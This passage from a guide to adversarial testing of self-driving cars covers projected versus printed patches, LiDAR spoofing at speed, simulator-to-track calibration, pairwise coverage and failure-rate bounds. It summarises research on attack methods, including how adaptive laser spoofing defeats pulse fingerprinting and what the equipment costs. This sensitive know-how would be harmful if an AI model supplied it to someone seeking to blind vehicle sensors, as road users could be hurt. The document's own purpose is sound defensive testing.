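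Biton and colleagues attribute the difference in results to printed colours and camera noise. They found that 99% of the pixels differed between the pasted patches and the printed ones. But 78% also differed between two photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart, so the size of the differences is better evidence for the effect of printing than their number. On a scale of 255 brightness levels, the largest difference averaged 221 for the patches and 75 for the unchanged scene.

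The researchers then replaced the printer with a projector. They projected a patch onto the object, photographed it, let the attack algorithm adjust the patch, and repeated the process. This let the algorithm account for the real colours and the camera's noise. With a single camera 1.5 m from a small stop sign, YOLO v3's confidence stayed at 1.00 with the printed patch and fell to 0 with the projected one. For a model car, the scores were 0.96 with the printed patch and 0.16 with the projected one. A tester who only printed digital patches would have concluded that both objects were safe.

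This attack requires the object to stand still, and it worked best with the strongest of three projectors. The level of room lighting made no significant difference, but the researchers varied it only between 100 and 400 lux. Daylight is commonly above 10,000 lux, so the indoor result can't be extended to a sunny street. The attack did work outdoors on a parked car and a stop sign, under conditions the researchers had chosen.

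### From simulator to real sensor

Driving simulators such as CARLA give testers full control over the viewpoint and the weather, but their streets are invented, and the simulator has to generate the image a camera would have taken. Older patch benchmarks such as APRICOT, from 2020, and REAP use real photographs. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) points out that each photograph fixes the distance, angle and lighting, so testers can't move the camera to see when the patch stops working.

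Yuan and Zhang's own method tries to combine the two. It uses Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a real scene from many photographs as a cloud of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs that a computer can draw from new viewpoints. They attach the patch to the surface of the object in the rebuilt scene, then move a virtual camera around it.

To check the method, the researchers printed patches for three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They took about 305 pictures per scene, worked out the camera's position for each, and rendered the same views in the rebuilt scene. For comparison, they tried the usual shortcut, an overlay, which warps a flat copy of the patch to fit the view and pastes it onto the picture. An attack succeeded if an image classifier gave the attacker's chosen label.

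| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Overlay | Rebuilt scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
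| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All views | | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The overlay was least accurate close up and from the side, where it predicted a 60% success rate for patches that almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang explain that an overlay keeps too much of the patch's front-facing appearance, which a real patch loses at a steep angle. But from more than 3 m away, the printed patches succeeded roughly twice as often as the overlay predicted.

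The rebuilt scene gave the success rate to within about five percentage points at distances up to 3 m, but overstated it by 15 to 17 points beyond that. This is a serious limitation for road signs, because a car has to recognise them from much farther away.

Yuan and Zhang also used rebuilt scenes to find out which design techniques make a patch more effective. Patches optimised for a single view had almost no effect from other viewpoints, and averaging over different viewpoints helped most. Penalising colours that a printer can't reproduce made little difference. This doesn't contradict Biton and colleagues' explanation, because the patches Yuan and Zhang compared were never printed.

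A simulation of a whole drive can also get the vehicle's own behaviour wrong. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared results from the same tests, some with adversarial examples, on a small physical car and in a detailed simulation of it. Only some outcomes carried over from one to the other. In some set-ups, the driving model's uncertainty in the simulator helped predict what the physical car would do, which could save some track time.

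Newer platforms make it easier to run a test in both settings. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one that connects the CARLA driving simulator to laboratory robots and five production cars and includes ten physical attacks. The paper gives no figures for how well the simulated and physical results agree, so a buyer would have to measure that.

### From a still scene to a moving vehicle

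A car's camera views a patch from many distances as the car approaches, and most printed patches work only at some of them. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that 24 cm patches on people were more effective at 1 to 1.5 m, based on 20 runs for each combination of distance and angle. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's average precision, a score that accounts for both missed objects and false reports, rose from 60% to 85% as the distance to a printed patch grew from 0 to 9 m.

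Biton and colleagues found the opposite with their projector. The median drop in the detector's confidence was 0.7% at half a metre, 15.9% at 1 m and 76.5% at 1.5 m. Their model car was only 33 cm long, and beyond 1.5 m the detector failed to detect it even without a patch. Distance weakens the detector as well as the patch, and an attack may work best where the detector already performs poorly.

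Laser attacks also have to hit a moving target. An aiming error of one degree puts the beam 1.7 m off at a distance of 100 m. Earlier researchers had attacked LiDARs moving at no more than 5 km/h, from at most 15 m away, so it was reasonable to doubt that LiDAR spoofing would work in traffic.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a device that uses an infrared camera to find a LiDAR by the laser light it emits, and a motor to keep the attacker's lasers pointed at the LiDAR. An ordinary camera found the LiDAR every time at 5 m but never at 10 m. The infrared camera found three different LiDARs in at least 90% of attempts at distances up to 20 m.

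The researchers placed the device beside a private road and drove a car with a LiDAR towards it from 110 m away, at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. They tried to hide a pedestrian with two attacks. High-frequency removal (HFR) floods the LiDAR with laser pulses so that it loses the real echoes. Adaptive HFR (A-HFR) is a version for LiDARs designed to recognise their own pulses. The researchers used a different LiDAR and detector for each attack. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h, with and without an attack.

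| Distance to the pedestrian | HFR on Livox Horizon | No attack | A-HFR on Hesai AT128 | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

HFR worked almost perfectly down to a distance of 20 m, which Sato and colleagues give as the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding the driver's reaction time. Speed made little difference. Between 20 and 30 m, the attack succeeded 97% of the time at 10 km/h and 96% at 60 km/h.

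A-HFR's effectiveness dropped more between the laboratory and the road. With the AT128 stationary indoors, the attack removed all the points in the target area. With the sensor on a moving car, it hid the pedestrian completely only beyond 40 m. At 20 to 30 m, the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without the attack, so the 50% in the table doesn't show that the attack had any effect. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to their receiver, which sometimes failed to detect the LiDAR's pulses and so didn't trigger the attack. A better receiver might fix this problem.

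Small changes in equipment made a large difference on the road. At 60 km/h and a distance of 20 to 30 m, one laser with a one-inch lens removed 61% of the pedestrian's points, and two lasers with two-inch lenses removed 97%. The detector seemed to fail completely only when about 95% of the points were gone, so a tester with one laser and the smaller lens might have reported that the attack doesn't work on moving cars. The parts for the two-laser device cost about $2,300, and the laboratory equipment that ran it cost another $11,400. The researchers say that a $400 instrument could replace the most expensive piece of that equipment, which would make the total affordable for a well-organised criminal.

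In these runs, a person drove the car and the pedestrian stood 2 m to the side of the lane. The researchers ran closed-loop tests with a small vehicle that steered itself using Autoware software. It stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but hit the inflatable car under the HFR attack. Another attack created a false wall, and the vehicle stopped for as long as the attack lasted. The vehicle travelled at no more than 5 km/h in the collision test and 15 km/h in the wall test. Sato and colleagues tested high speed and self-driving separately, so a crash at 60 km/h remains an inference, though a plausible one.

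### From the controlled site to open traffic

The evidence is thinnest for the last change. The 2018 sticker attack on YOLO v2 worked less well outdoors than indoors, but even the outdoor test was staged. Wang and colleagues' tests on commercial cars also took place on a closed site. On its SABER programme page, DARPA describes the operational risks of attacks on military AI as "largely unknown".

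Sunlight is one of the few field conditions for which Sato and colleagues give useful figures. Their simplest method for finding the LiDAR picked the brightest point in the infrared picture. This worked well indoors, but outdoors the brightest point was sometimes a street light reflecting the sun, and the method tracked a slowly approaching LiDAR in only 68% of frames. A neural network that looked at three frames at a time tracked it in 95%, so better software largely overcame the problem.

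An attack in the field would face other obstacles. The test road was straight and flat, and the device aimed only from side to side, which was enough because the researchers knew the LiDAR's height in advance. On a bumpy road, it would also have to aim up and down. There was also no other traffic to block the laser.

Traffic can also help the attacker. On an empty road where the car has ten independent chances to detect a stop sign, a patch that works 90% of the time on each chance hides the sign for the whole approach in only 35% of approaches. If a van ahead blocks the view for all but three of those chances, the figure rises to 73%. A track test without other vehicles would underestimate how often this patch succeeds in such traffic.

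Rain and fog could likewise weaken an attack or help it, because they blur the fine detail of a patch but also make a clean sign harder to detect. None of the comparisons above measured their effect. Yuan and Zhang list weather, shadows, motion blur and reflective surfaces among the factors missing from their rebuilt scenes.

### Does a laboratory result set an upper limit?

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a DARPA call for research proposals, argues that earlier research gives a "large upper bound" on how effective attacks will be in practice. Researchers often give themselves access to the model's weights and complete control over its input. An attacker in the field may have neither, and has to cope with changing light, weather, glare, movement and the sensor's processing. These difficulties should make attacks less successful than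 they were in the laboratory, but DARPA does not say by how much.

The argument that laboratory success rates are an upper limit is strongest for access to the model. An attacker with the weights can do everything an attacker without them can, so losing access never helps. Field conditions, however, affect the defender as well as the attacker, so they can make an attack more effective. Darkness makes a pulsed lamp far more effective, and a van in front of the car can help a patch. The laboratory rate is therefore a reasonable first guess at the upper limit for any particular attack, but not a guaranteed one.

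There is a bigger problem for a manufacturer that wants to rely on the limit. Let $L_a$ be the success rate of attack $a$ in the laboratory and $F_a$ its rate in the field. Even if field conditions always made attacks weaker, the tests on a set of attacks $A$ would only establish that

$$\max_{a\in A} F_a \;\le\; \max_{a\in A} L_a$$

The attacker is free to use an attack outside $A$, about which the inequality says nothing.

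LiDARs with pulse fingerprinting appear to send their pulses in pairs, randomly vary the gap within each pair, and reject echoes with the wrong gap. In an earlier laboratory test, HFR had a success rate of 2.1% against this feature. Treating that figure as an upper limit would have made fingerprinting look like an excellent defence.

Sato and colleagues suspected that the few successes were lucky matches. If the LiDAR tolerates an error of $T_\alpha$ in the gap, and the attacker fires a pulse every $T_A$, the chance of a match is

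$$p = \min\left(1, \frac{T_\alpha}{T_A}\right)$$

With a tolerance of 42 nanoseconds, an attacker who fires once every 1,000 nanoseconds gets a match about 4% of the time, and one who fires every 42 nanoseconds always gets one. HFR couldn't fire that fast because its laser overheated and lost power. A-HFR fires only while the LiDAR is scanning the object to be hidden, so the laser can cool for most of each rotation. In a stationary test on two fingerprinted LiDARs where only the attack changed, HFR removed at most about 20% of the points, while A-HFR removed 96% on one and 100% on the other.

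Laboratory tests miss some attacks because they leave out the part of the system being attacked. For example, feeding finished images to a detector can't reveal a pulsed-light attack on the camera. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that deliberate electromagnetic interference can make a LiDAR malfunction even though its modules undergo strict electromagnetic compatibility testing. These tests are mainly meant to catch accidental interference from other equipment, while an attacker can search for the most damaging signal.

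Attackers can also design for field conditions from the start. DARPA suggests glare-resistant printing to make patches more reliable. A low success rate in the laboratory is therefore good evidence that the system resists the attacks tested, but much weaker evidence that it resists attacks in general.

### Calibrating a cheap test against an expensive one

Cheap tests are still useful if the organisation knows when their results differ from those in the field. It can find out by running a sample of attacks in both settings, for example in a simulator and on a track, with the same version of the system and the same definition of success. It should then compare the success rates and the ranking of the attacks, and record the conditions in which simulator results no longer predict track results.

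The following figures are invented. A carmaker tries six attacks on a stop sign and counts how often the car crosses the line.

| Attack | Simulator | Track | Rank in simulator | Rank on track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 80% | 55% | 1 | 1 |
| Patch B | 70% | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Patch C | 60% | 35% | 3 | 4 |
| Image projected onto the sign | 40% | 30% | 4 | 5 |
| Random stickers | 10% | 5% | 5 | 6 |
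| Pulsed lamp | 5% | 45% | 6 | 3 |
| Average | 44% | 37% | | |

The averages are only seven points apart, which might seem good enough. The ranking looks worse. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of $n$ items using the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each item:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 12}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.66$$

Without the lamp, the correlation would be exactly 1, meaning the rankings would be identical. The lamp probably causes the mismatch because the simulator produces finished pictures and doesn't imitate the camera's separate exposures. The carmaker therefore has to test pulsed light on real cameras, even if the simulator is accurate for everything else.

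For the other five attacks, the rates on the track add up to about 0.67 times the rates in the simulator. The carmaker can use this factor as a rough correction, but first it has to check whether the factor holds in other conditions. It tests Patch A again, with these results (also invented):

| Condition | Simulator | Corrected prediction | Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 80% | 54% | 55% |
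| Rain | 76% | 51% | 50% |
| Low sun | 78% | 52% | 20% |
| Night | 70% | 47% | 75% |

The correction works on a dry day and in rain. In low sun, the simulator overstates the danger of the patch, which wastes some engineering time. At night it understates the danger, which could get somebody killed. The carmaker should therefore use the simulator only for printed and projected patterns in daytime, when the sun is not low, and test everything else on the track. It should also try the correction on a new patch, since any correction factor will roughly fit the attacks it was calculated from.

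Overall averages can also hide disagreement in real comparisons. Yuan and Zhang measure agreement as 100% minus the gap, in percentage points, between the two success rates. By this measure, the overlay agrees with the printed patches 93.5% overall but only 40.3% close up and from the side. The overall figure is higher because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The rebuilt scene scores 99.3% overall but about 84% beyond 3 m, so Yuan and Zhang sensibly focused their later experiments on near and medium distances.

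Defences can also rank differently against digital and printed patches, so a manufacturer that relies on digital tests may choose the wrong one. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a defence called PAD did well against digital patches, but many others did better against printed ones. PAD found the printed patches but also tended to mistake people for patches, which caused detection errors.

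Physical tests also need care, or other tests can't be reliably calibrated against them. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that physical tests of patches are often unsystematic, and describes a more controlled set-up with life-sized cardboard figures, fixed lighting and a screen that displays the patches. This makes it much easier to compare two patches fairly. But the screen also removes the effects of printing, so the resulting rates still need to be checked against printed patches outdoors.

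The choice of which attacks to test on the track matters most. Track time is expensive, but some of it has to go to attacks that fail in the simulator. If the carmaker tested only attacks that succeed in the simulator, it would find every false alarm but would never try the pulsed lamp, which scored 5% in simulation.

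## Test coverage: how much a set of tests shows

Coverage measures what share of a stated space of attacks and conditions the tests have sampled. The percentage means nothing until somebody writes that space down. For the stop sign, this means listing the attacks, sensors, distances, speeds, light levels, weather and traffic situations the carmaker wants to consider.

A short list might contain six attacks on the camera, five light levels, four distances, three speeds and three kinds of weather. That makes $6 \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}080$ combinations, so a carmaker that has tested 540 of them has 50% coverage. If an engineer then adds "empty road" and "vehicle ahead" to the list, because a van ahead can hide the sign, the number of combinations doubles to 2,160 and coverage drops to 25%, although the tests are the same. The carmaker could just as easily raise the figure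 by deleting "night" from the list.

A small test space is easy to cover fully. Mohan and colleagues tested planning models on an Audi and ran all 27 combinations of three models, three crossings and three conditions (no attack, a one-step attack and a ten-step attack). This is 100% coverage, but the space included only three crossings in one German city and one limit on the size of the attack.

Some combinations can't occur and don't belong in the total. *ComOpT* (2021), which describes a tool for generating driving tests, gives the example of a left turn on a straight road. Each value on the list also stands for many situations. One run with one patch under one street lamp counts as covering "patch at night", although another patch or a darker street might give a different result.

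There is no obvious standard list to copy. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who work on testing such systems and identified seven demands from their answers, including more comprehensive testing criteria and more diverse corner cases. Most respondents worked at research institutes, so the survey is weaker evidence about carmakers.

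### Every pair in 30 tests

A simulator can run all 1,080 combinations, but few track budgets can cover that many. Pairwise testing needs fewer tests because it requires only that every value of each factor appear at least once with every value of each other factor. The example has 173 such pairs, for instance "projected image at dusk" or "rain at 30 mph", and each test contains ten of them. Pairing six attacks with five light levels takes at least 30 tests, and 30 are enough here if the tester spreads the distances, speeds and weather carefully over them.

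Free software can spread tests across the possible combinations. *A Tutorial on Sim-ATAV* (2019) includes a plan that uses 16 tests instead of 48 for four car speeds, three starting positions and four pedestrian speeds. The reduction is much larger with more factors. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) describes tests that varied 16 features of a street scene, such as fog, walking speed and the colours of cars and clothes. There were about 31 billion possible combinations, and 47 tests covered all 2,562 pairs of feature values.

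Pairwise tests leave most larger combinations untested, as the figures for the stop sign show.

| What the tests must include | Number in the space | Minimum number of tests | Covered by the 30 pairwise tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 173 | 30 | 173 (100%) |
| Every combination of three values | 699 | 120 | At most 300 (43%) |
| Every combination of four values | 1,386 | 360 | At most 150 (11%) |
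| Every combination of all five | 1,080 | 1,080 | 30 (2.8%) |

A pulsed lamp much like the one Domeke and colleagues simulated might work only at night and from the shortest of the four distances. In a set of 30 tests, exactly one uses the lamp at night. If the tester assigned the distances without regard to the lamp, that test has a one in four chance of using the shortest distance. If the lamp also works only at the lowest of the three speeds, the chance of testing it under the right conditions falls to one in twelve. The carmaker could truthfully report that it had tested the lamp at night, at short range and at low speed, even if it had never tested all three together.

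The case for testing small combinations of factors comes from ordinary software. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors cause most software failures, and nearly all failures involve no more than six. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) had not seen a fault that needed seven. Studies cited in LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* found that pairwise tests can find 50% to 97% of faults. Pairwise tests could miss, for example, a medical device fault that occurred only when four conditions were met at once, including that 31 days had passed and that the patient had received a dose on demand.

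NIST therefore suggests testing combinations of four to six factors, which it calls "effectively exhaustive" within reason. This is doubtful for physical attacks. A program often fails because a few conditions in its code are true together, whereas a detector combines thousands of pixel values, many of which the attacker can adjust. Pairwise testing avoids obvious gaps in the conditions tested with few tests, but it can't cover every pattern that someone might print on a patch. Even for ordinary faults, *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) recommends adding other methods such as random sampling, because a failure may depend on more factors than the test plan combines.

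### What a run of failed attacks proves

A single run says little even about the combination it tests, since an attack can fail once and succeed the next time. Suppose an attack has a true success rate of $p$ and the runs are independent. The probability that it fails $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which such a streak would have a probability of only 5%:

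$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs, all without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

The tests on commercial cars used three runs per combination, and an attack that fails in all three could thus still work more often than not. For larger numbers of runs without a success, the bound is close to $3/n$. A single success in 30 runs would raise the bound from 9.5% to about 15%.

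The carmaker would need 324,000 runs to get the bound down to 1% for each of the 1,080 combinations. At three minutes per run, that is almost two years of driving day and night.

The bound also gets weaker when a carmaker makes many such claims at once. If it tests 11 attacks 30 times each and every attempt fails, each 9.5% bound has a 5% risk of being wrong. To be 95% confident that all 11 bounds hold, the carmaker can divide the 5% by 11, which raises each bound to 16.5%.

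Test runs can easily fail to be independent. If a tester prints one patch and drives past it 300 times on a sunny afternoon, the 1% bound applies only to that print on that afternoon. More runs under the same conditions would not show what happens with another printer or on a cloudy day.

A tester could instead draw a new combination at random for each of the 300 runs. The result then covers the whole space, but only as an average. If $q(x)$ is the probability of drawing combination $x$ and $p(x)$ is the attack's success rate there, the bound applies to

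$$\bar p = \sum_x q(x)\,p(x)$$

Like the 6.67% for the commercial cars, this figure is an average and may not show the worst case. The average could be 1% even if about ten of the 1,080 combinations succeed every time. An attacker who knows one of them will wait for the right weather and almost certainly succeed. If only one combination always succeeds, 300 random draws have a 76% chance of missing it.

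### Ways to look for the worst combination

Unlike random sampling, a guided search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next test, so it needs a score that shows how close the car came to failing. For the stop sign, this could be the distance between the front bumper and the line when the car stops. If a patch reduces the distance from 5 m to 2 m, the search next tests similar patches and conditions. A score that records only whether the car crossed the line can't guide the search until the first violation.

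*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes guided search as one of the most widely used methods for testing driving systems, although even simulated drives can be slow and expensive. The 2018 study with the 47 pairwise tests compared three methods, giving each 200 simulated drives and repeating the comparison 20 times. The researchers looked for near misses and very gentle collisions, because ordinary crashes were too easy to find. Purely random drives did worst on average. Starting with the 47 pairwise tests and then varying the positions and speeds at random did better. The best method combined pairwise tests with guided search, starting with the same 47 tests and using the results to guide the remaining 153 drives.

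A newer study shows how much the results depend on how the search is guided. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, tested a small rover that uses a camera to follow a taped track. They searched for noise patterns of at most ten small circles in the camera image that would send the rover off the track. They ran 30 searches with each method, allowing 1,000 attempts per search.

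| Search method | Patterns that sent the simulated rover off the track (median) | Time per search (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 53.85% | 3,752 s |
| Evolutionary, without a map | 57.5% | 4,556 s |
| Evolutionary, with a map of influential image regions | 70.0% | 5,915 s |

An evolutionary search keeps the best patterns so far and makes small changes to them. By itself, this wasn't significantly better than unguided search. The clear improvement came from the map, which the researchers calculated from the model's gradients, so a tester without the weights couldn't have used it. The methods also had the same number of attempts but not the same amount of time. In the time the best method took, the unguided search could have made over 50% more attempts.

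Sohail and colleagues then tried 60 of the patterns on the real rover, after simulating each one twice. The rover stayed on the track in 59 of the 120 simulated runs, but in 28 of those 59, the same pattern sent the real rover off. The real track had tighter turns, which may explain some of the difference. A carmaker should therefore report simulated and physical coverage separately.

Some guided searches find too few failures to be worth running. *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (2022) compared several tools for finding failures in a driver-assistance system. With a limited budget, three of them found one failure or none in many experiments, while others regularly found more. A carmaker should try a new search tool on a system with known faults before concluding that its car is safe because the tool found no failures.

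Aiming for higher coverage isn't necessarily an efficient way to find faults either. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) compared two ways of generating road maps to test a simulated car into which researchers had put seven faults. Maps designed to cover more situations revealed 5.05 of the faults on average, compared with 4.50 for random maps, a difference the researchers did not consider practically significant. Random testing had particular trouble with two faults that appeared only when the car overtook. Coverage is most useful for faults like these, which depend on situations that rarely come up by chance.

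Gradient-based optimisation is the most powerful method for designing the pattern itself. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels with three colour channels has 30,000 values to adjust. A tester who can only query the model might need thousands of queries to learn which values matter, while one with the weights can calculate the effect of all 30,000 in one pass. Taking more optimisation steps also strengthens the attack. With the same limit on the size of the change, the one-step attack by Mohan and colleagues moved the end of the planned path by 1.8 to 2.9 m, while the ten-step attack often moved it by more than 5 m. A carmaker that reports only that a gradient attack failed has therefore left out an important detail, the number of steps.

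Testers usually can't use gradients to choose the weather or traffic, though, because most simulators and all real roads have no formula to differentiate. A practical compromise is to choose the conditions with a guided search and optimise a new patch for the most promising ones.

### Repeating a test or trying a new one

Every repeated run takes up a simulation that could have tested a new combination. *Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) examines this trade-off for simulators whose results vary from run to run. With 1,000 simulations and 20 scenarios per round, a search can complete 50 rounds if it runs each scenario once, but only ten if it runs each five times. The paper calls repetition infeasible on realistic budgets and recommends instead averaging each result with those of similar scenarios the search has already tried.

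Some combinations still need to be repeated at the end. If all 1,080 combinations had a true success rate of 5%, running each once would produce about 54 successes. The tester might mistake these for the system's weak points, although only chance would separate them from the rest. The carmaker should run the worst combinations again, perhaps 30 times each, and calculate each one's success rate from the new runs only.

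A crude simulator can also help testers make better use of limited simulation time. In a 2025 drone-testing contest, entrants placed obstacles so that a drone would fly within 1.5 m of one, and each simulated flight could take several minutes. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes an entry that first estimated the flight path with a much simpler simulator to predict how close the drone would get to the obstacles.

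### What human testers add

None of these comparisons included a human red team, so they can't show whether a week of human effort is more useful than a week of computing. The strongest argument for using people is that a search program searches only the set of attacks it is given. It can find the worst of 1,080 combinations, but it won't add a new attack to the set, such as the cardboard box DARPA's Marines used.

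Nobody knows what share of the possible attack ideas a red team has tried. A carmaker can roughly estimate how many weaknesses remain unfound by hiring two teams that don't talk to each other. Suppose one finds ten weaknesses, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all weaknesses, there are $8/0.4 = 20$ in total. The teams have found 14 different ones, so about six remain.

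Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and counting how many of them are in the next catch. The method assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find, but both teams will find the easy ones, so the true number left is probably higher than six.

### Neuron coverage

For several years, researchers hoped to measure coverage inside the neural network instead. Software engineers often check what share of a program's lines their tests execute, but this is nearly useless for a neural network, where almost any picture runs through the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports that a few inputs could execute 100% of the code while activating less than 34% of the neurons. The paper introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates:

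$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{\left|\{\,n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \ \text{for some}\ x \in T\,\}\right|}{|N|}$$

$N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ is the set of test inputs, and $\mathrm{out}(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The tester chooses the threshold $t$, and coverage depends heavily on it. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a six-neuron network whose coverage is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

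Full coverage can also take suspiciously few tests. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) cites an experiment in which 25 slightly altered pictures of handwritten digits were enough to reach 100%.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether sets of tests with higher neuron coverage are better. They added a term to two gradient-based attacks that made the generated pictures activate more neurons, and produced 2,095 sets of tests for eight models, including two that steer a car. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the number of successful attacks in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Sets with higher coverage also tended to contain less natural pictures. The researchers warn against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests, though they don't call it useless.

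*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier coverage-guided tools probably found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, and that their high coverage was incidental. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites a comparison that is consistent with this, in which a coverage-guided tool was less effective than an ordinary gradient-based attack.

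Defenders of coverage can reply that it is meant to measure breadth, which is separate from finding faults, a distinction Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) make in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. A test set containing only adversarial pictures may find many faults and still leave most normal driving untested. Kim and colleagues also say that any coverage measure should have a known maximum, never fall when a test is added, and not depend on the order of the tests.

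NLC, a prominent recent measure, fails all three. It is based on how widely the neurons' outputs vary. If two tests give outputs of +10 and −10 for a neuron, the variance is 100, but adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. To prevent this, NLC leaves out any test that would lower the figure, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same pictures 20 times and got values that differed by up to 10.42%.

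The share of combinations of attacks and conditions that have been tested has all three properties, as long as nobody changes the list of combinations during testing. It is also easier to act on, because each untested combination, such as the pulsed lamp at night, is a specific test that an engineer can schedule on the track. An engineer who learns that the tests have missed 5% of the neurons doesn't know what to try next.

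### Writing an honest coverage statement

The claim "We achieved 100% pairwise coverage" could be true of the 30 tests above but would still mislead most readers. A useful statement includes the test space, the number of runs, how the testers looked for the worst case and what they left out. The arithmetic behind the 30-test plan is real, but the system and the results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
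|---|---|
| System under test | Software version 4.2 with front camera B |
| Definition of success | The car crosses the stop line |
| Stated space | Six attacks, five light levels, four distances, three speeds and three kinds of weather: 1,080 combinations |
| Planned track tests | 30 combinations, one run each; all 173 pairs and 269 of 699 combinations of three values |
| Result of planned tests | No successes |
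| Search for the worst case | 600 simulated approaches guided by stopping distance; new patches optimised with the model's weights for the 20 worst conditions |
| Worst case found | An optimised patch at dusk in rain: 4 successes in 30 new track runs, or 13%, with a 95% upper bound of 28% |
| Not tested | Other traffic, snow, speeds above 35 mph, two attacks at once, tape on the lens, 430 combinations of three values |

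The system would have looked flawless if the testers had run only the planned tests. The search found a patch that makes the car run the stop sign about once in eight approaches. That is the worst case the testers found, so the true worst-case rate may be higher.

The last row also needs careful reading. SoS-VO's *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* treats untested combinations as a sign of the remaining risk. It reports that 7,489 tests of a NASA spacecraft left about 6% of the pairs untested, while a set of tests for TLS, which encrypts internet connections, left more than half. These figures measure how much was left untested, not the probability of failure, because an untested combination may be safe.

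The carmaker should also give its reason for each omission. It may have left out snow because the software does not let the car drive in it, and two attacks at once because the money ran out. If a later version of the software lets the car drive in snow, somebody has to notice that the reason for leaving it out no longer applies.

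## Where tests belong in development, who runs them and what stops a release

*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on using civilian research in defence systems, recommends testing continuously instead of at a single gate. It also points out that finding failures in simulation is far cheaper than in the field. If a carmaker leaves all its adversarial tests until the week before release, the results apply to exactly the version that customers get. But a weakness found in the detector at that stage may take months to fix, and the company has already bought the cameras and announced the launch date.

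The table shows when each test is run during the stop-sign car's development. The costs and times are rough estimates and could easily be several times higher for a large robotaxi programme.

| Stage | Test | Cost | Speed | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Threat model, with an effort score for each attack | A few days' work for several people | One or two weeks | None, since nothing runs yet |
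| Training and model test | Automated attacks on every trained detector | Computing time, perhaps $100 per detector | Overnight | Low: pictures only |
| Integration | Simulated drives, then the real computer and camera on a test bench | Cents per simulated drive; $100,000 or more for a bench | Seconds to minutes per run | Medium: whole system, artificial road |
| Before release | Red-team days on a closed track | Several thousand dollars a day | About three minutes per run | High, but without ordinary traffic |
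| Operation | Monitoring and outside reports | Staff to review alerts and reports | Days to months after an attack | Complete, but somebody may get hurt |

### From the threat model to the test track

The threat model comes first because it affects which parts to buy. If it includes an attacker with a pulsed lamp, engineers can ask camera suppliers how their products merge exposures before ordering 100,000 of them. The organisation should also define success and set pass marks at this stage, before anyone knows which marks the system will struggle to meet.

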